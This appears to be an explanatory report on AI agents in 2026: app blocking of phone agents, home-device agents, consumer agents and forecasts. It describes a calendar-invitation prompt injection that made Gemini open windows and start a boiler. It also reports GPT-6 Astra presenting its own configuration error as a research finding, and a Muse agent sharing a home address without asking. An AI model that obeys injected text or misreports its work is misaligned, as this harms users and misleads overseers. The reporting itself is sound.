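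According to China Ningbo Net's *腾讯、阿里、美团……155款应用拒绝了豆包手机* (2026), 155 apps had refused to let Doubao's agent operate them by the end of October 14. Tencent and its affiliates accounted for 66, Alibaba and its affiliates for 23, Kuaishou and its affiliates for 14, and Meituan and its affiliates for 11. Several banks and all three large telecom operators also refused. A user might want Doubao to find a friend's restaurant suggestion in WeChat, book a table through Meituan and pay with Alipay. All three apps are on the list, so the agent can't complete any of these steps, however good its model is. Hsiao (2026), in *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*, concludes that the question is now whether apps will let a model operate a phone, rather than whether the model can.

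Users can still open all these apps by hand, but they may sometimes run into problems. On September 24, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings was showing warnings about their device and logging them out. Doubao replied that its assistant had not operated the game. The cause was still unconfirmed in mid-October. If the game was reacting to the assistant's presence, people who buy a phone with an agent could lose access to an app they never asked the agent to use.

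### Amazon v. Perplexity

The best-known dispute in the United States is over a website rather than a phone app. In November 2025, Amazon and Perplexity began a public fight over Comet, Perplexity's browser, whose agent can shop on Amazon through the user's account (Campbell, 2026, *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*). Amazon sued and won a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have kept the agent off its site while the case continued.

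The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals overturned that order on August 4, 2026. Amazon had relied on computer hacking laws, which prohibit accessing a computer without authorisation. The judges found that the user, not Perplexity, accesses the site through the agent (Rijo, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, 2026), so they thought Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim. They added that a ban "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban*, 2026).

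Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). On September 10 the court let the ruling stand, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Rijo concludes that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". That goes further than the ruling, which decided only whether to keep an injunction, not who wins the case. The ruling also doesn't oblige Amazon to make its site work for agents, so a shop could still try CAPTCHAs or other technical barriers. The reasoning may not cover every kind of agent. Comet runs on the user's own computer, but an agent in a data centre connects from its developer's machines, which makes it harder to argue that only the user is accessing the site.

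### Access rules in the EU

The EU's Digital Markets Act requires the companies behind the largest platforms, including Apple for iOS and Google for Android, to give other companies free access to the same phone features that their own services use. The platform companies may still take necessary and proportionate steps to protect the operating system. The maker of a rival assistant could use this rule to argue for the same kind of screen control that Gemini has on Android.

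But this duty falls on the operating system's maker, not on every shop, bank or delivery service with an app. It could give Europeans a wider choice of agents without giving those agents access to more apps. It also leaves room for argument over which restrictions security requires, since a sandbox prevents outside software from tapping in any app.

### The arguments over blocking

Apps refuse agents for different reasons. In *151款应用拒绝接入豆包手机助手，微信、淘宝、王者荣耀、DeepSeek在列* (2026), Lü explains that messaging apps hold private conversations, shops have to settle who is responsible for a wrong order, and banks have strict rules on identity. Games have to stop players from using software to cheat. Prompt injection is another worry, especially if an agent can reach both chats and payments. A company that accepts agents may also have to handle complaints about the agents' mistakes.

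Money is also at stake. Shopping apps sell advertising among their search results, and a person may never see those ads if an agent picks the cheapest coffee for them. Whoever controls the assistant can also direct customers to its own services. For example, Lü's request for a latte named no shop and ended up in ByteDance's app. Doubao had few alternatives during the first 30 days, and each refusal by a rival makes this outcome more likely.

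The main argument against blocking agents is that people should be able to delegate what they are allowed to do themselves. Someone who can order groceries by hand can ask a relative to do it on their phone, and it isn't obvious why an agent should be different. Delegation matters most to people who find small screens hard to use, and Rawles and colleagues list accessibility among the benefits of such agents. Refusals can also protect companies from competition. Doubao's refusal list includes the rival AI assistants DeepSeek, Kimi, Tencent's Yuanbao and Alibaba's Qwen.

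Security justifies some limits on agents better than others. If the danger is a fraudulent payment, an app can let the agent fill a basket and require the user to pay. Gemini and Doubao already leave payment to the user in most cases. A shop that also stops agents from comparing prices needs another reason, most likely lost advertising. Messaging apps have a stronger case for blocking agents completely, because an agent can leak a private conversation once it has read it, and the other people in the conversation never agreed to give it access.

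## Agents that control home devices

Many app companies try to block agents, but a smart lamp or thermostat is useful only if other software can control it. A home agent can therefore usually work through connectors and rarely needs to use a screen. It faces different problems because devices lose their connection, people move them or operate them by hand, and a mistake can leave a door unlocked all night.

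### From a spoken request to a locked door

Suppose someone tells a smart speaker, "Make the house ready for bed."

1. Software turns the recording into text, unless the model can process sound directly.
2. The harness sends the model the request with a list of the home's rooms, devices and current states, or gives it tools for looking these up. The list might show an unlocked front door, three lit lamps and a thermostat set to 21°C.
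3. The model works out what the user probably wants, such as locking the door, turning off the lamps and lowering the heating to 17°C.
4. The model requests these actions, and the harness passes them to a hub, which is a device or program that connects to everything in the home. The hub sends the commands, often using Matter, an industry standard for how home devices communicate and operate.
5. Each device acts and reports its new state, and the assistant tells the user it has finished.

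The agent depends on the names in the list. If the owner moved the "hall lamp" to the nursery without renaming it, an agent asked to turn off the hall lamp may turn off the light in the nursery. Requests can also be ambiguous. Masood, Vasisht and Gupta (2026), in *Trail*, described a home with two lights to three small, older language models and asked them to "turn off the light". All three chose the living room light, although nothing in the request indicated that one.

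The device states that an agent reads can be out of date. If someone unlocked the back door with a key and the lock hasn't reported it, the agent sees the door as locked and doesn't lock it. A lamp that loses its Wi-Fi connection while on will stay on even if the hub sends a command to turn it off. The agent can notice this only if it waits for the lamp to report its state instead of assuming that the command worked.

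Even when a device correctly confirms a command, the user may not yet have the result they wanted. A thermostat can confirm its new target at once, but the bedroom may take an hour to cool. *SynthDCB* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a test with simulated homes, cars and phones, therefore checks the room's temperature as well as the device's setting.

Scheduled commands are especially easy for an agent to get wrong without noticing. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home that follows Matter's rules. When an agent schedules a command for eleven o'clock, the simulator confirms only that it has stored the command. If the command fails at eleven, the agent receives no error. Seo and colleagues modelled this on real home systems, which can't check a command in advance because the devices may change in the meantime. GPT-4.1 repaired at most 18.5% of the failures in any category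 when asked to review its own schedules, compared with 55% to 67% when the system told it immediately that a command had failed.

### Fixed commands and language models

An older voice assistant has a fixed set of commands. It may not recognize "I'm off to bed", but it runs the same code every time a user says "turn off the kitchen light". A language model can handle both requests, though it may interpret the same words differently another time. It can also do more than the user asked. In *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (2026), an agent was told to save energy if nobody was home, and it locked a door as well as turning off the appliances.

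Language models can also be slow. In SimuHome's tests, GPT-4.1 took an average of 23 seconds to carry out an explicit command, and GPT-5.1 took 79. These were research agents running 2025 models, but the delay helps explain why some people dislike the new assistants. Martin Thalberg, who had relied on Alexa for years for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio, switched off its language-model version, Alexa+, after a week. He complained in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) that Amazon had spoiled exactly the things that used to work.

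Developers can combine the two approaches by letting a model interpret the request while ordinary software restricts what the model can do. Home Assistant, a program for running a smart home, does this. According to *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026), a model that uses Home Assistant's standard connector can give only preset types of command to devices the owner has made available, and can't change the system's own settings.

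Another option is to use the model once and keep the result. For example, the model can write a bedtime routine that the hub then runs every night. A mistake such as omitting the back door would recur every night, but the owner can read the steps and correct them. Reusing earlier results can also make an agent more accurate. The agent in the energy-saving example started with no saved results, and reusing them raised its success rate by up to 18%.

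Trail restricts the model further. It asks the model to choose a room, then a device in that room, then an operation that the device supports, and each list of choices includes "none". The model gives each option a probability, and Trail multiplies the three it selected:

confidence = p(room) × p(device) × p(operation)

If the model is 90% confident in each choice, the overall confidence is 73%. Trail refuses the request if the overall confidence is below a set threshold. On a test that changed the homes and their descriptions, Trail was right 85.3% of the time, compared with 69.8% for a similar-sized model trained to write commands freely. On a test of varied everyday wording, Trail came within four points of the best alternative.

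This design guarantees that the device can carry out the command, but the command can still be wrong. When a user in a room at 21°C asked for it to be "a bit warmer", Trail set the thermostat to 26°C.

### What current models can do

In 2025 leading models were poor at recognising impossible requests. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) simulated 100 homes with at least 47 devices each, and some instructions involved devices or functions the home didn't have. When a request covered several devices and every part of it was impossible, GPT-4o never got the whole answer right. It recognised many of the individual problems, but missing one counted as failing the whole request. Four worked examples raised its score to 61.9%. Requests that mixed possible and impossible actions were harder, and even with examples the best model, o3-mini, handled only 38.5% of them correctly.

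The newest models are far better at this. In Zhu and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra handled 97.0% of the partly impossible requests correctly, carrying out the possible parts and reporting the rest. The two tests differ, and the newer one includes cars and phones, but a gap this large probably reflects real progress.

Of the 22 models tested, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on home tasks, completing 86.5% of 1,281. GPT-6 Astra completed 79.2%, but some of its failures were minor. When it was asked to list the devices or rooms that met a condition, 129 of its 132 failed attempts included the correct list plus an unnecessary extra answer.

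Both models scored about 98% on tasks that only required setting devices to a given state. That is a high benchmark score, but a household that gives 20 such commands a day would still have a failure about every two and a half days, far more often than with a light switch. The average also doesn't show whether the same command works every evening, because Zhu and colleagues ran each task at most three times and didn't report pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed.

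The evidence on automations is mixed. In *SMH-Bench* (June 2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 85.2% of all tasks when it could inspect the home step by step, but on 64.0% of tasks that required a lasting rule, such as turning on the stair lights whenever a sensor detects movement. Its success rate on these tasks was 70.7% when it received a summary of the whole home at the start. Models also became less reliable as the homes grew to 135 devices.

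In Zhu and colleagues' newer test, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 96.4% of the tasks that depended on timing. However, two tiny models that failed every other kind of task passed 18.7% of the timing tasks, so some of those tasks probably require little or no correct action.

Agents still have trouble with vague instructions. On a smaller set of 150 home tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 78.7% of the time with direct instructions, 67.3% with colloquial ones and 42.0% with vague ones. A direct instruction might be "Set the bedroom lamp's brightness to 20%" and the vague version "Make the bedroom light a little dimmer". Both versions had the same target, so the comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because someone who asks for "a little dimmer" would accept many settings besides 20%.

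People also point at things or say "my room". Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *OmniSmartHome*, tested 16 models that process images and sound, using simulated scenes and recordings of real people. The table shows how often the best model overall and human participants identified the right device:

| How the user indicates the device | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Names it | 95.3% | 97.8% |
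| Describes the sound it is making | 97.6% | 93.1% |
| Gives its position, such as "on my right" | 87.5% | 93.4% |
| Points at it | 76.4% | 97.3% |
| Refers to "my room" | 72.4% | 91.7% |

When four other models misread a pointing gesture, they chose the device nearest the speaker's hand or body about half the time. When a speaker said "my room", those models often never looked up who was speaking or which room was that person's. A better harness could fix much of this by supplying that information automatically. Pointing also requires a camera, which many smart speakers lack and some people won't want in a bedroom.

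### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

By October 2026, Alexa+ was free for all Amazon Prime members and worked on Echo speakers and displays, tablets, the Alexa app and the web, according to Hively's *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about* (2026). It opened in Japan on October 29 as a free early-access service. Amazon will later charge 3,000 yen a month there, but Prime members will pay nothing extra, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026).

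Alexa+ can do more with a device if the manufacturer connects more of the device's functions to it, and in July Amazon released tools that let manufacturers do this. Amazon also introduced Amazon Wallet, which lets users pay for bookings by voice (Mehrotra, 2026, *Alexa+ just quietly became way more useful*).

Voice control is already common. When Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan, it said Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart home actions there over the past year (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！* (2026)). Alexa+ wasn't yet available in Japan during that period, so the figure describes the older assistant and isn't evidence that people have adopted the new one. At that volume, even a 98% success rate would mean about 52 million failures a year.

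Google began moving households from Google Assistant to Gemini for Home in autumn 2025. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) reports that the change brought mostly complaints for the first year. In August 2026 users were still criticising Google for missing and broken features, according to TechRadar's *‘I just hope this all gets fixed soon’*. *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands, faster timers* (Keverenge, 2026) describes turning off the bedroom lights, setting a timer and seeing who is at the door as "recurring headaches" on Google's devices.

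Google released several rounds of fixes that autumn. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that by November 25 Google had made common home commands faster for everyone and fixed faults with follow-up commands and with stopping music. Some users had begun to change their minds. Steele describes a Nest Mini owner who had put off the update and expected it to be horrible, but was impressed by how quickly Gemini switched the lights.

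The complaints and praise don't show how often Gemini fails, because people rarely write about routine successes, such as a lamp turning on. The repairs are better evidence that basic commands were faulty, because Google itself acknowledged the faults. Thalberg could switch Alexa+ off, but Google plans to retire Assistant on its home devices in August 2027, so Google's customers will lose the older alternative.

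### Locks, ovens and a calendar invitation

In a home, the harm from an agent's mistake depends mostly on the device. If an agent turns off the wrong lamp, the user notices and turns it back on. An oven that starts in an empty house could cause a fire, and a pipe could burst if the heating stays off during a frost. A camera can expose a family's private life without any visible change in the room.

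Small models can make dangerous mistakes even with simple requests. Masood and colleagues told the three older models, "good night, secure the front door". Two wrote commands the lock couldn't accept. The third unlocked the door before locking it, so a dropped connection between the two commands would have left it unlocked. Models this small matter because they can run inside the home without sending private data to a company.

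As with files and bank accounts, the most dependable safeguard is to deny the agent access. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* gave its agent broader powers than Home Assistant's standard connector allows, but left critical devices out of the test home. An owner can do the same by giving an agent access to the lights but not the oven.

A less drastic rule lets an agent lock a door but requires a PIN to unlock it, as some voice assistants do. The agent could still lock someone out, but it couldn't open the door to a burglar without the PIN. The hub or lock, not the model, should check the PIN.

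Zhu and colleagues warn that an agent that does well in their simulator may not be ready to run a real home. For locks, heating and similar devices, they recommend separate safety tests, managed permissions, human oversight and a way to reverse actions. Reversing an action doesn't always undo the harm, since a burglar could get in before the agent relocks a door.

An outsider may also cause the mistake through prompt injection. In *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025), researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation to a user of Google's Gemini. After the user asked about upcoming meetings, the assistant turned on lights, opened a window or started a boiler. The researchers rated the practical impact as minor because the user could easily reverse these actions. That rating is reasonable if someone is home, but a window left open in an empty house is more serious.

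The researchers reported the attacks to Google, which added defences, including confirmations for sensitive actions. Confirmations suit windows and boilers better than lights, because few people would put up with approving every change to a light.

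## What people delegate, and how agents do in the field

On phones and in homes, an agent can use only certain apps or devices. The general-purpose personal agents of late 2026 can attempt almost any kind of errand, because they have their own computers and links to services their users already have.

### Dots, Muse and their rivals

A Dot runs in the cloud but appears to its user as a conversation in the ChatGPT app. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, describes his first days with one after the launch on September 29. At first it could use only the tools he had connected to ChatGPT and approved, and it asked for more access when a task required it. He found these requests natural rather than annoying. The Dot could also use his Mac, but only one at a time and only while ChatGPT was open there. To switch it to another Mac, he had to give permission from that machine, which was awkward when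 he was working somewhere else. Each user gets a single Dot, so all its jobs share one conversation, which Voorhees couldn't search.

Many of the tasks OpenAI advertises for Dots involve monitoring. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot notices that a TV the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper. It checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. The Dot can safely do everything before the request unsupervised, because if it misses the sale, the user is no worse off than without a Dot.

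US subscribers still approve a Dot's purchases, through a feature called ChatGPT Wallet, according to *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026). OpenAI also plans to give Dots their own email addresses. Colleagues could then copy a Dot in on a message, but strangers would have a new way to send it hidden instructions. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Dots can already sign in to websites with passwords from a password manager, so a hijacked Dot could do more harm.

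Dots on personal accounts first required a $100-a-month plan. On December 2 OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, saying that more efficient models had made this possible. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) explains that since November OpenAI has sent some of the Dots' tasks to cheaper models than GPT-6 Astra. One of the newest, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as Astra on the harder tasks in LifeVal, OpenAI's own test of everyday jobs such as booking classes, ordering groceries and unsubscribing from email lists. The savings matter for an agent that works all day, but different models may handle the same errand in different months, which makes a user's past experience a weaker guide to whether the next attempt will succeed.

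Voorhees points out that Meta's Muse can join the private network that links a user's machines, which would have solved his problem with several Macs. He also notes that Grok Bot lets one person run several agents. Google's equivalent is its general-purpose Gemini agent. Anthropic's closest product is Claude Cowork, which is more for office work than household errands.

### Accounts, regular use and unsupervised use

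By October 21, six weeks after Muse's launch, people in the US and Canada had set up more than 10 million accounts, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. That is a lot of interest in a new product, but the total includes anyone who tried Muse once and never opened it again. The number of people who give it a task every week would be a better measure of regular use. Having access to an agent is even weaker evidence of use than setting up an account. OpenAI turns Dots on by default for companies with ChatGPT Enterprise, so an employee can have one without asking for it.

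Even regular users may not leave an agent unsupervised. Someone might have a Dot fill a grocery basket every Friday but still read the list before paying. People can also leave an agent unsupervised without meaning to. Matt Robb expected his Muse to ask him before giving out his home address, but it gave the address to a buyer without asking.

Near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but that includes people who only chat with it, so it doesn't show how much people delegate to agents. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* describes more relevant polling, which found that people who use AI for work still mostly use it for part of a task. They therefore have to do the rest themselves, and will often see the AI's contribution before anyone else does.

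### What people hand over

Most of the evidence on what people delegate comes from work done at a computer. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) examines 177,000 agent tools that developers built to a common standard for connectors. The earlier usage studies it reviews found that people use agents in many fields, but use those that can take action mainly in computer-based jobs. For example, people use Perplexity's Comet mostly in knowledge-intensive occupations. People in richer countries use agents more, though most of the research covers American platforms and may miss different habits in China. As of March 2026, there was little evidence on how common action-taking agents were.

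Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that programming makes up a large share of this use. So few of the actions in that study were irreversible that purchases and sent messages must have been rare too. They could still occur in a larger share of tasks, since a single task can contain hundreds of actions and end with an email.

Programming came first partly because programmers can often check an agent's work by running it. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of how people use OpenAI's Codex, notes that the product began in April 2025 as a tool for software development, where results are comparatively easy to verify. Codex has since expanded to other work. A wrong hotel booking can be harder to spot, because the confirmation email looks the same whether or not the dates are right.

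Companies advertise agents for far more than programming. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, reviewed the advertised uses of 102 commercial agents and sorted them into orchestration, creation and insight. They then had 31 people try typical tasks from each group with Operator and another agent, Manus. The participants were generally impressed but had serious difficulties. The agents often couldn't do what people assumed they could, and were poor at judging their own limits, which made them hard to work with.

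More recently, *CAP* (2026) tested commercial browser agents on tasks that span several websites and require complicated actions or close attention to what is on the page. Comet had the highest partial completion, 48.0%, but fully completed only 6.0% of the tasks. Genspark and Dia had some of the lowest partial scores and probably gave up early, since they took less than two minutes per task, compared with 16.3 minutes for people. Another agent, which combined GPT-5 with the program Browser-Use, spent 15.3 minutes per task but reached only 15.0% partial completion.

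These tasks are deliberately hard, so Comet surely fails less often at ordinary shopping. Still, an agent that finishes half of a job spread over several websites can leave its user with a hotel booked for one week and a flight for another.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

In February 2026, Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, tested agents on three tasks of the kind he and his colleagues did at work. The agents failed all three, but he predicted that they would succeed by the end of the decade.

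In a larger trial that followed in October, six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

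In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch's staff judged the agents' work by the standards they apply to one another. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if an employee had submitted it. The agents may have met the easier requirements and missed the hard ones, so a person could have had more than 35% of the work left to do.

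In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on their output too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. Someone reading only the report could have believed it, because the mistake was visible only in the settings.

Newer models have not changed the result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch ran the trial in November with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, and that none met the standard for an employee. The trial still covers a small number of tasks from one unusual employer, a research group whose work depends more on judgment than tasks such as processing invoices do.

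### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a broader test, made up of 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The projects came from 358 freelancers and were worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, an average of $600 each. Human reviewers compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

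When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%, which is six projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 6.3%. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.)

Some of this rise comes from the Center for AI Safety's improvements to the harness, as well as from better models. Agents in the newer tests had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and sending them back until it accepted the work or the money ran out. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 is fairer because both had these improvements, though Fable 5's budget was $150 per project instead of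 $50, to cover its higher prices.

At these success rates, agents don't yet clearly save money. If Fable 5 spent its full $150 budget on every project, each acceptable one would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer's price. The real figure is lower because many projects finished under budget. But a client would also have to review an average of more than six deliverables to find one good enough, and might need an expert to recognize it. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a client would discover only by opening it.

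In such a varied mix of work, the kind of project is a better guide to what to delegate than how long it takes a person. Agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the projects took professionals longer, whereas on METR's software tasks it falls. Agents took minutes to finish some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music that a skilled person could write down quickly.

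### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finish tasks for the company's own researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

Results varied widely around this average. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking on training runs, in which a new model learns from data, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex code to run finished models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). Some researchers used as much as $23,000 worth of AI in a day.

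Few other workplaces are likely to match these results yet. *The Shift to Agentic AI* describes OpenAI as an unusually favourable environment, where staff know the models well, share tips and face no limits on how much AI they use. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate, and probably kept some that they expected an agent to fail.

### Why results in the field are lower than benchmark scores

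Real work often has standards that nobody has written down. In Epoch's trial, Fable 5.1 had many examples of the organisation's graphics but still produced a cluttered chart, while an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. A script can check whether a chart contains the right numbers, but writing one that detects clutter is much harder.

Benchmark designers also tend to supply everything an agent needs. Epoch AI notes that even the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index were reviewed to make sure their instructions and materials were complete. A real client may forget to attach a floor plan or change their mind after seeing a draft. The models Epoch tested had about as much information as a new employee, but a new employee can ask a colleague for help.

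Automatic grading can make the gap look larger. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for its index and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as human reviewers, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, more than twice as many. It still ranked the models correctly, so such a judge can show which agent is better while greatly overstating how good both are.

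Checking takes time that benchmark scores leave out. Suppose a job would take a person T hours, the agent succeeds with probability q, and checking its work takes c hours. If a failed attempt is useless and the person has to do the whole job again, delegating saves time only when

c < q × T

For a three-hour task, OpenAI's success rates give these limits:

| Kind of task | Success rate | Longest check that still saves time |
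| --- | --- | --- |
| Checking on training runs | 79% | 2 hours 22 minutes |
| All two-to-four-hour research tasks | 46% | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Complex code for running finished models | 25% | 45 minutes |

Delegating can be worthwhile even when the agent usually fails, if failures are quick to spot. An agent that succeeds a quarter of the time is useful if a ten-minute test shows whether its code works, but not if someone has to spend an hour reading every line. People can accept more failures or slower checks if they can reuse part of a failed attempt, but less of either if the check misses some failures.

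### Narrow tasks that run with little help

These trials may make agents look less useful than they are, because people rarely need an agent to replace an employee or a freelance architect. They can give it a narrow weekly task, check whether it works, and stop supervising it once it does.

Epoch's trial originally included making a basic chart, but the researchers removed the task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing the task made the models' results look worse, because the trial kept only the tasks they couldn't yet do. Any test that drops tasks once agents master them will keep showing agents failing, even as they take over more of the work.

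Agents are also well suited to jobs where something else limits the damage from their mistakes. An agent that watches an internet bill for price rises can run unsupervised for months, because its user still receives the bill and could notice a rise the agent missed. The near-perfect scores in Artificial Analysis' office test suggest that some routine document work may also need only occasional checks.

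There is much less evidence that people let agents work unsupervised on jobs where a mistake would have serious consequences. Epoch says its chart-making is only partly automated, and "most of the time" implies that someone still has to catch the bad charts.

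## The forecasts compared with what happened

In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 looks like*, an imagined history of the next five years. In it, people in 2022 dream of an assistant that will buy them a USB stick on request. Excitement is intense in 2023, although most of the apps don't work. In 2024, developers get impressive results but still can't make an AI do most tasks acceptably every time. The entry for 2026 opens with "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned."

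Kokotajlo's dates were about right, since Muse and Dots both launched in autumn 2026. But he expected developers to train language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they used programming, maths and web research instead. He told Collier, in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026), that he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years. People also tend to revisit old forecasts that came true, so one good record is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks.

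Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates gave a longer deadline. On November 9, 2023, he predicted in *AI is about to completely change how you use computers* that within five years, or by November 2028, people would tell their device what they wanted in everyday language instead of opening a different app for each task. He called the software that would do this an agent, and Fortune (2023) summed up the forecast as an executive assistant for everyone. People can already get some errands done this way, but only in apps that agents are allowed to operate.

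The best-known forecast came from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who wrote in *Reflections* (2025) that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year and "materially change the output of companies". A year later, Newport, in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*, judged that this hadn't happened. He described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

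Newport accepts that agents had become very good at programming, but complains that nothing comparable appeared for other work, such as the paperwork and hotel bookings that OpenAI's product chief had promised. By September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was earning money at a rate of over $500 million a year, so some companies had changed how they wrote software. Altman's forecast was therefore right about programming but not about most other jobs, though he had said only that it "may" happen.

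### AI 2027's unreliable agents

Kokotajlo and several co-authors published a second scenario, *AI 2027*, in April 2025. It is famous for its account of superhuman AI in 2027, but its forecast for mid-2025 was modest. It predicted that companies would advertise agents as personal assistants that could order a burrito or add up a month's spending. The agents would ask before buying anything, few people would use them, and they would be "in practice unreliable". The best ones would cost hundreds of dollars a month.

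*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, called this passage broadly accurate and added that coding agents may have been slightly more reliable than expected. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, also found that the scenario had correctly predicted that agents would not come into wide use.

The scenario forecast that the best OSWorld score in mid-2025 would be 65%, compared with 38% for Operator and 70% for a typical skilled person. By that July, the best model working through the screen alone had reached 43.9%, and *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) was already arguing that progress was slower than forecast. An agent built on GPT-5 passed 65% in early October, a few months later than forecast.

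AI Futures Project estimated that progress across all the measurable predictions for 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. It has since raised that estimate to between 70% and 90%.

### The sceptics

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted that companies would hype agents endlessly in 2025 but that the agents would be "far from reliable, except possibly in very narrow use cases". He later judged that 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for the year had come true, including this one. The evidence supports this prediction, but he set no threshold for "reliable", and his exception could cover programming, where agents did best.

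He also told Newport, more boldly, that the language models behind these agents would never be able to deliver what companies had promised. One year is too short to settle that claim, but it looks weaker now than it did then. Agents built on language models score 98% on routine office work in a browser, the kind of work ChatGPT Agent failed at.

Andrej Karpathy co-founded OpenAI and later worked on self-driving cars at Tesla. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said this would be the decade of agents rather than the year of agents. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* contrasts this with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who had declared 2025 the year of agents.

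Much of this dispute is about definitions. Willison (2025) had accepted 2025 as the year of agents the day before he heard the interview. He then noticed that by "agent" Karpathy meant something like an employee or intern a company would hire, a much stricter standard than his own.

Some forecasts were much bolder than Altman's, including one that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. Yiyou Sun, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, helped build a test of that prediction, with tasks that came from working professionals. Agents completed about a quarter of the tasks, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks*.

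### Forecasts with numbers

The website AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast the best OSWorld score at the end of 2025. The best score at the time was 24.5%. The median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, according to Epoch AI, so the score rose about a third more than expected. The respondents were not generally sceptical about AI, since half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

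People who gave low forecasts tended to think that OSWorld required visual skills that language models lacked. They probably didn't know how many of its tasks agents could do without using the screen. XLANG Lab also repaired OSWorld that July, so everyone had been forecasting scores on a version of the test that nobody had seen yet.

Twelve forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus did better, with a latest estimate of 71.9% on the question *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?* But they could revise their forecasts as new scores came out, so the estimate may mostly reflect scores that had already been published.

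Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress and now works at METR, came third in the AI Digest survey. She published new predictions on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, on January 14, 2026. The longest 50% time horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes. Her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and she gave a 60% chance that the horizon would be between 15 and about 40 hours.

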